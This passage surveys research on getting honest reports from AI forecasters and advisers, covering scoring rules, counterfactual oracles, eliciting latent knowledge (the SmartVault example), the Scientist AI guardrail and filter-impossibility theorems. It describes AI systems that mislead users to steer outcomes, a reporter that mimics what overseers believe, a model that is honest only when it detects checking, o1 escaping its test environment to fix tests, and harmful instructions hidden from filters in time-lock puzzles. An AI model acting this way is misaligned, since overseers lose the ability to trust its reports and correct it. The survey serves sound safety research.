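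This lowers the village's chance of finding water from 60% to 55%. If the village chose the other site only 1% of the time, the chance would be 59.5%, but the scores would depend much more on luck. The village must also keep its promise and drill even where it expects to find nothing.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes a way to avoid random choices. The decision-maker scores forecasters on how well they predict a separate signal, such as the village's own survey of both sites, so their payment doesn't depend on where the village drills. This only works if the village has such a survey. If the survey is poor, the forecasters will earn more by predicting its mistakes.

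Another remedy is to give the forecaster a stake in the result. For the village, one suitable score is

y − (y − p)²,

where p is the forecast for the chosen site and y is 1 if the village finds water and 0 if it doesn't. This is one point for water minus the squared error, and it equals a rule that Chen and Kash attribute to Othman and Sandholm. Honest forecasts now earn 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while sending the village to B earns 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01.

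The forecaster still has no reason to be accurate about the rejected site, because it could report anything below 0.6 for B without changing its score. The reader of an outcome report needs an accurate forecast for B to judge how much better A is.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a forecaster who recommends an action and predicts its result. They showed that the suitable scoring rules all amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the project. They also proved that no such rule can strictly reward accuracy about any feature of the result other than its expected utility, a single number for how good the result is expected to be. A ferry company could therefore reward an accurate forecast of the overall value of sailing, but could not also reward an accurate forecast of the chance of an injury. If there are several forecasters, none should be able to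 profit when the project fails.

Shares have another drawback for an AI system, because a system that earns points for water has a reason to bring about that result in any way it can. Its report should therefore be its only way of influencing the result.

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who both worked on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, later proposed a third remedy, which is to score competing forecasters jointly. Each forecaster's score is the other's error minus its own. Suppose the village drills at the site with the highest forecast from either of them. If one reports 0.05 for A and the other honestly reports 0.6, the village drills at A, and the dishonest forecaster has an expected error of 0.54, compared with 0.24 for the honest one. If both understate A, either can gain by switching to the truth. Sending the village to a site that is easy to predict no longer helps, because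 it lowers both errors equally.

The village never has to choose the worse site on purpose, but it needs two forecasters who know the same facts and don't cooperate. Two copies of one AI system might make the same mistakes, and then neither would lose points for them.

The fourth remedy is Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, a system that only answers questions. A random process hides a small share of its answers from everyone, and the developers train the system only on these hidden answers, by comparing them with what happened. Since nobody read the hidden answers, they couldn't have influenced the result, and the system gains nothing by trying to influence people with the answers they do read.

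Asked how many people will catch flu this winter, the oracle predicts how many would if nobody read its answer. This is useful as a warning, but the number will be too high if the warning leads people to get vaccinated. Predicting the effects of actions needs an extra step, because when an answer is hidden, the village has to choose where to drill without it, and the developers learn only about the site it chooses. If villages without an answer always drill at site A, the system gets no data about site B.

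They could choose by tossing a coin instead. If the process hid 5% of the answers, the average chance of water would fall from 60% to 58.75%. The design also fails if anyone sees a hidden answer, or if a program reads the system's logs and acts on them. If results take ten years to arrive, the training data also takes ten years to arrive.

For most outcome reports, the easiest protection is probably to train on results that the forecasts couldn't have affected. The other remedies matter when a system has to learn from decisions it has influenced.

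### Predictions of the reader's own choice

A forecast can also influence people who don't know its content. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four online studies with 1,305 people. The main task was based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory.

Box A contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but not what the system had predicted. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. In the comparison groups, a random device determined the contents of Box B instead. A third study used imagined situations, such as whether to turn down a job interview because another employer had already based its decision on a prediction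 of that choice.

| Study | Participants | Gave up the sure gain without a prediction | Gave it up with an AI prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boxes | 200 | 26% | 41% |
| 2: boxes | 601 | 15% | 45%, or 42% after chatting with the AI |
| 3: imagined situations | 303 | 11% | 27% |

Across the first two studies, an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). In the third study, 37% gave up the sure gain when a human expert had made the prediction, so the effect wasn't unique to AI.

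In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. For half of them, the system always predicted that they would take both boxes. In the last round, 31% of this group still took only Box B, about twice the share with a random device in the second study. But fewer did so over time, and the system's accuracy across both groups rose from 51% to 59%, although its predictions never changed.

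The "AI" in these studies predicted nothing, so the results show the effect of believing in a prediction. That belief doesn't fully explain the choices. If the system is right with probability a, and a person treats their own choice as evidence of what it predicted, taking only Box B earns 3a dollars on average and taking both earns 1 + 3(1 − a). Taking only Box B earns more only if a is above 67%. Participants in the second study put the accuracy at about 62% on average, and at that accuracy taking both would earn $2.14 and taking only Box B $1.86. Naito and Shirado found no significant difference in estimated accuracy between those who took one box and those who took both.

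The data also do not fully support the claim that AI predictions narrow the futures people consider. Naito and Shirado inferred this from participants' choices and explanations of those choices. They did not measure how many possibilities anyone had considered, and every participant had the same two options.

These results don't apply to most outcome reports, which predict what will follow from an action rather than which action the reader will take. They are relevant to systems such as the one for planning surgery on children's legs, which also estimates whether the hospital's surgeons would operate. A designer could hide that estimate until the surgeon has written down a plan. The designer could also test for narrowing directly by asking surgeons to list every treatment they would consider, then comparing the lists from those who had and hadn't seen the estimate.

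## Judging reports from systems that know more than their users

The remedies for a forecaster that gains by misleading people all depend on somebody eventually seeing the outcome, as when a village drills a well and everybody can see whether there is water. But some consequences stay hidden for years or permanently, and an AI system may be much better than its users at working out what they are. The users then have to decide whether the system is safe to run and whether to believe its reports.

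### Whether a system that only reports is safe

Holden Karnofsky used "tool" to mean a system that displays the best action instead of carrying it out. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but would have no motive to trick anyone, just as Google Maps has no goal of getting a driver to take a particular route. If more data would help, a tool can only recommend collecting some and explain why. He contrasted tools with "oracles", which have the goal of answering questions helpfully, a goal he thought designers would find very hard to specify.

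Whether a system has a reason to mislead people depends on how developers trained it, not only on whether it can act. A route planner has no such reason, but the language models that many people now consult as advisers may have one. LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI without goals of its own, explains the difference in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Developers first train language models to imitate human text and then reward them for answers that users approve of. This can teach a model to praise a user's bad plan, even if the model can't carry out any of it.

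In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objected that the calculation an AI does before it displays its results can itself be dangerous. A planner for hard problems can't check every possible plan, so the plan it finds depends on its search method as well as its goal. He used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that could outperform them would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

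He also doubted that people could check the result. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted.

A designer might respond by rewarding the planner for explaining its plans well, but this also rewards it for influencing what people believe. If its score depends on how accurately users foresee the result, it can predict failure so convincingly that they give up, which makes the prediction come true. A planner scored on how good the result is can instead tell users something false that leads them to the result it counts as good.

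Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that a planner that ranks plans by their final results will favour those that people don't want to stop until it is too late, because a plan that people would stop halfway achieves nothing.

Some of what Yudkowsky described is now common. Language models write and run programs while working on a problem, and their search can find actions nobody had in mind. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. o1 could run commands, so the example doesn't show that a system without this ability would be dangerous.

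People can often test a prediction without following the reasoning behind it, so his point about checking is too broad. For example, a laboratory can make the protein and measure its shape. But testing doesn't help if making the protein is the dangerous step, and it isn't possible if the prediction is about something nobody can measure.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if tools were safe, people would replace them with agents. He applies Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when one of its steps gets faster. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI system can only double the speed. He also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some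 as trivial as a misclick.

His other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. It can also take no action and work as a tool, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

The economic argument for agents has held up well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, whereas Karnofsky had expected advanced AI to run as a tool by default. However, Amdahl's law matters much less when a decision is rare and its effects are slow. If a doctor spends ten minutes reading a report about a six-month course of treatment, an instant decision would save almost no time.

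The argument about intelligence concerns how well systems perform and doesn't address their honesty. The training that makes a system a good agent may also teach it to write reports that get its plans approved, even if it takes no actions itself. So even if agents outcompete other systems in the market, people who approve an agent's actions still need to know whether they can believe its reports.

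### The guarded vault

The best-known version of this problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge: How to tell if your eyes deceive you*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center published in December 2021. Latent knowledge is information that affects a system's predictions but that its users can't see.

*Core assumptions of ELK* describes the report's hypothetical SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A *predictor* takes the current sensor readings and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show after those actions. A planning program then looks for actions that are predicted to lead to a good picture.

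Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, while others let in a thief, who might put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The camera would then show the same picture as when the diamond is safe, but to predict that picture correctly, the predictor may have had to predict the tampering.

Suppose the vault's manager has three options for tonight (the figures are invented).

| Option | Chance that the camera shows the diamond tomorrow | Chance that the diamond is there tomorrow |
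|---|---|---|
| Lock the inner door | 98% | 98% |
| Post one guard | 95% | 94% |
| Let a contractor service the cameras | 99% | 40% |

If the manager had only the camera column, she would call the contractor. She needs the last column, and in this example the predictor has the information to fill it in. To extract that information, the developers train a *reporter*, a second program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Will the diamond be there tomorrow?"

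The developers can train the reporter only on nights for which they believe they know the answer. Suppose they have 10,000 such nights, and the camera showed what really happened on every one. A reporter that translates what the predictor has worked out will answer every question about these nights correctly. So will a reporter that works out what a person watching the camera would believe. Christiano and colleagues call these the *direct translator* and the *human simulator*. In the contractor's case, however, the direct translator gives the manager 40% and the human simulator gives her 99%.

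Users may lack information that the system has, even when both have exactly the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. Its operator receives the same laser measurements but can't work out the shape of an object from thousands of points.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which give whatever the system considers most probable, so an honest system can be wrong. By natural extension, an honest entry in an outcome report states the system's own probability. Friedl and colleagues proved that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests that rewarding true answers is a good way to train honesty, but they also proved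 two results about how it can fail.

The first is about mistakes in the training data. Suppose that on 20 of 1,000 nights, a photograph fooled the people who recorded the answers. An honest reporter would agree with them on 980 nights, and a human simulator would agree with them on all 1,000, so training would favour the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every system that gets the best possible score under all conditions is dishonest.

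The second applies even if every answer in the training data is correct. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside the training data, and nothing in the training method favors one system over another that scores equally well, training may produce the simulator.

The theorem shows that this may happen but doesn't establish how likely it is. In real training, neural networks learn some patterns more easily than others, so the result may still be an honest reporter. The theorem shows only that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty.

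### Two remedies that fall short

One remedy is to collect more evidence than the cameras provide. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* discusses holding back whole kinds of sensor data. This works best if faking the held-back data takes different work from faking the rest. For example, developers could put a scale under the diamond and keep its readings for checking the reporter. If a thief hides the empty stand behind a photograph of the diamond, the scale reads zero, but a reporter that predicts what someone watching the cameras would believe says the diamond is still there.

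But the developers could then end up with a reporter that predicts what someone watching both the camera and the scale would believe. It would pass every check until a thief left behind a stone of the same weight. The predictor may have picked up signs of such a theft in the earlier readings, but people don't know what signs to look for. Extra sensors make theft harder, but for any set of sensors, some reporter could predict what a person relying on them would believe.

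Christiano and colleagues also considered favouring simpler reporters. The direct translator may only have to look up a fact the predictor already has, whereas the human simulator must model how a person interprets a video. If the look-up takes 1,000 lines of code and the model of a person takes 50,000, a penalty for length favours the direct translator.

The penalty fails if the predictor represents the world very differently from people. It might track the positions of atoms and have nothing that corresponds to "the diamond". Translating its state into an answer might then take 200,000 lines, and the penalty would favour the human simulator. A predictor that learned from human writing has probably learned a lot about what people believe, which would make simulating them even easier.

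The theorems of Friedl and colleagues don't address this difficulty, because they assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer about the diamond would be.

### What experiments have achieved

If researchers change something inside a model, they know the right answer when they ask the model about it. A 2026 experiment by Damiano Fornasiere and others at LawZero did this with language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. While a model read a text, the researchers either blanked out some of its *activations*, the numbers that its internal units produce, or added random noise to them at one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed.

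All the models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to tell blanking from noise after a few labelled examples in the prompt. Models can therefore report at least some facts about their internal state. Reporting on the vault is much harder, because the researchers knew what they had changed, while nobody has a list of the predictor's beliefs about tomorrow's thefts to compare with its report.

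The result could also mean that tests of reports are less reliable. Developers have used blanking during training, so a model that can detect it might be able to tell training from real use. It could then give honest reports only while developers are checking.

Other researchers read the activations from outside. Friedl and colleagues cite *activation oracles*, language models trained to explain the activations of other models, which Karvonen and others introduced in 2025. They also cite an earlier attempt by Mallen and others to recover knowledge from "quirky" language models. They call for more tests on models with deliberately hidden knowledge, and for studies of whether honesty on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't. The vault's manager needs the second kind of study, because the manager will use the reporter on the nights that nobody could label.

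### The Scientist AI proposal

Developers could try to build a system that has nothing to gain from dishonesty, instead of extracting honest reports from an ordinary model. Yoshua Bengio, who is LawZero's scientific director, and his colleagues proposed such a system in 2025 and called it *Scientist AI*.

The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The inference machine doesn't rely on one theory but averages over many, weighted by how probable each theory is given the data:

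P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

In the contractor example, suppose the data implies a 40% probability that the firm is honest and a 60% probability that it works with thieves. If the risk of losing the diamond is 3% if the firm is honest and 98% if it works with thieves, the overall risk is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 98% = 60%.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a *guardrail* for agents. The guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the guardrail would let the vault's agent lock the inner door (2%) but not post the guard (6%) or call the contractor (60%).

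*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version, whose central component is called the Predictor. Its training data separates facts, such as direct measurements and proven theorems, from records of what people said. If a guard wrote "The diamond is in the vault", the data records only that the guard wrote it. That the diamond was in the vault is a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability as part of explaining the note.

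This addresses the human simulator directly, because the manager can ask about the diamond rather than about what a guard would say. But this only works if the Predictor treats these as different questions. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because a single fact can explain many records at once. For example, the diamond's presence would explain the guard's note, the camera's picture and the insurer's inspection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this premise needs empirical tests.

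The premise resembles the preference for simpler reporters and may fail in the same way. The statement "Everything a person could check looks normal" also explains the note, the picture and the inspection. That statement and "The diamond is there" differ only on nights when a theft leaves no trace people would notice.

Developers train the Predictor on fixed data and never reward it for what happens after people read its answers, which removes the incentive to influence what happens. Bengio and colleagues call this property *consequence-invariance*. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of releasing an answer, and the guardrail uses those forecasts.

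LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a worked example. A user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, compares that with the risk if it releases nothing, and returns "no prediction".

The 2026 paper measures the difference in log-odds:

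excess risk = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

where p₁ is the probability of harm if the system releases the answer and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. If p₀ were 1% in the toxin example, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

Designers should work out what a threshold allows at different starting risks before setting it. A threshold of 1 lets the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, so the risk could go from 1% to 2.7%, or from 20% to 40%. A separate limit on the absolute increase would prevent the second case.

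**The safety case.** The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

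These two figures are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which a randomly chosen Predictor would almost never give. They also argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the bound is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it.

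The safety case also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, or honest mistakes. For someone reading an outcome report, an honest mistake about an irreversible action can do as much harm as a lie. The safety case sets requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't provide a finished method. It measures safety against the best estimate from the available data, and that estimate may understate a danger.

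Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Predictor can support its answers with explanations in ordinary language, and training penalises it if the probabilities in an explanation are inconsistent. But the Predictor may hold beliefs that it can't put into words. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. The two papers share an author, Francis Rhys Ward.

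LawZero released the safety case in July 2026 and proposed experiments to test its assumptions. Its research page lists the study of disturbed activations but no test of the Predictor itself. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that developers could attach to existing models. Until somebody publishes results for such a guardrail, Scientist AI is a carefully argued design that builders can't rely on.

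### What the filtering theorems cover

A guardrail could report honestly and still miss a harmful plan because it can't recognise the harm in time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen to filters that check a language model's inputs or outputs.

Their main proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which a sender can create quickly but which takes others a set amount of computing to open. In one version, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, and using more computers doesn't appear to speed this up. Someone hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and puts it in a prompt. The language model runs long enough to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

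Another of their theorems concerns outputs, which matter more for a guardrail that checks an agent's plans. Every language model has a counterpart that runs about as fast and produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. A filter that can't tell harmful plans from harmless ones blocks the same share of both, so to stop 99% of the harmful plans, it would have to refuse 99% of the harmless ones.

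Ball and colleagues apply the output theorem to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that one Scientist AI could propose experiments and a more powerful one could check them for danger. According to the theorem, even the more powerful one may miss some dangerous experiments. Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone would use an untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent. That objection is weaker than the theorem, because people may still want the agent to do work that a system limited to estimating probabilities doesn't do.

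The theorems have important limits:

- They prove that such models exist, not that ordinary training produces them.
- They rely on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography.
- They cover filters that see a model from outside, not ones that can examine its internal workings.
- The output theorem uses a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Ball and colleagues note that if harm is easy to recognise, a filter is easy to build.

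For an outcome report, the last limit is probably the most useful. A command to delete 212 named records leaves little room for a hidden harm, and a dry run would show most of it. A long business plan leaves much more room. Ball and colleagues describe one that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. A builder who limits an agent to short commands with known effects makes its reports much easier to check. The theorem gives no such assurance about a system that writes long strategies, even if its harm forecasts are completely honest.

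### What a user can check today

Resolved forecasts are the obvious place to start, but if the company settles them with the same cameras that fooled people, the direct translator and the human simulator would both have excellent records, and the manager couldn't tell them apart. The manager needs a more reliable check on at least some nights, such as opening the vault and having a jeweller test the stone.

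She should choose those nights at random, after the system has made its report, so that the system can't be more careful when it expects an inspection. If 100 random inspections find no false report, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of reports are false in a way the jeweller could detect. The inspections provide little evidence about reports on an option nobody has chosen before, such as a new contractor.

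**Independent predictors** can reveal errors that one system would miss. The manager can ask a second system the same question without showing it the first system's answer. If each system misses 10% of thefts independently, the two together will miss only 1%. But if both miss the same 8% because they learned from the same kind of video, the second system can catch at most another 2% of thefts.

A second system used to check the first should come from a different developer and use different evidence, such as door records and weight measurements instead of video. Disagreement between the two is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is weaker evidence that their reports are correct, because two systems that learned from human judgements may both be predicting what people would believe.

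**Internal representations** offer a check that doesn't depend on the system's words. A developer can train a *probe*, a small program that estimates from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. If a report gives a 99% chance that a diamond will be in its vault, but the probe suggests that the model treats this as false, someone should open the vault to check.

The probe has the same weakness as the reporter, because developers train it on cases they can label. It might detect what a person would believe instead of what the model has worked out. Friedl and colleagues point out that AI systems may not have beliefs that a probe can read. A probe is therefore more useful as a warning than as proof. Most users can't access a model's activations, so they have to ask the developer how often the probe and the reports disagreed and, in the cases where someone found out,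 which was right.

They should also ask whether the developer trained the model to agree with the probe. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to give feedback during training. This could make the model more honest, but it could also teach the model to produce activations that satisfy the probe, and agreement between the two would then be very weak evidence of honesty. A developer who trains with one probe should keep a different one for testing.

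The manager can also check, without any access to the model, whether an action would change the evidence she relies on. The contractor would be alone with the cameras all night, so she could learn little about the diamond from a good picture the next morning. An action that affects cameras, logs, alarms or the people who do inspections deserves an independent check first, however good its forecast looks. If she can't arrange one tonight, she can lock the inner door and have the cameras serviced when somebody can stand next to the diamond.
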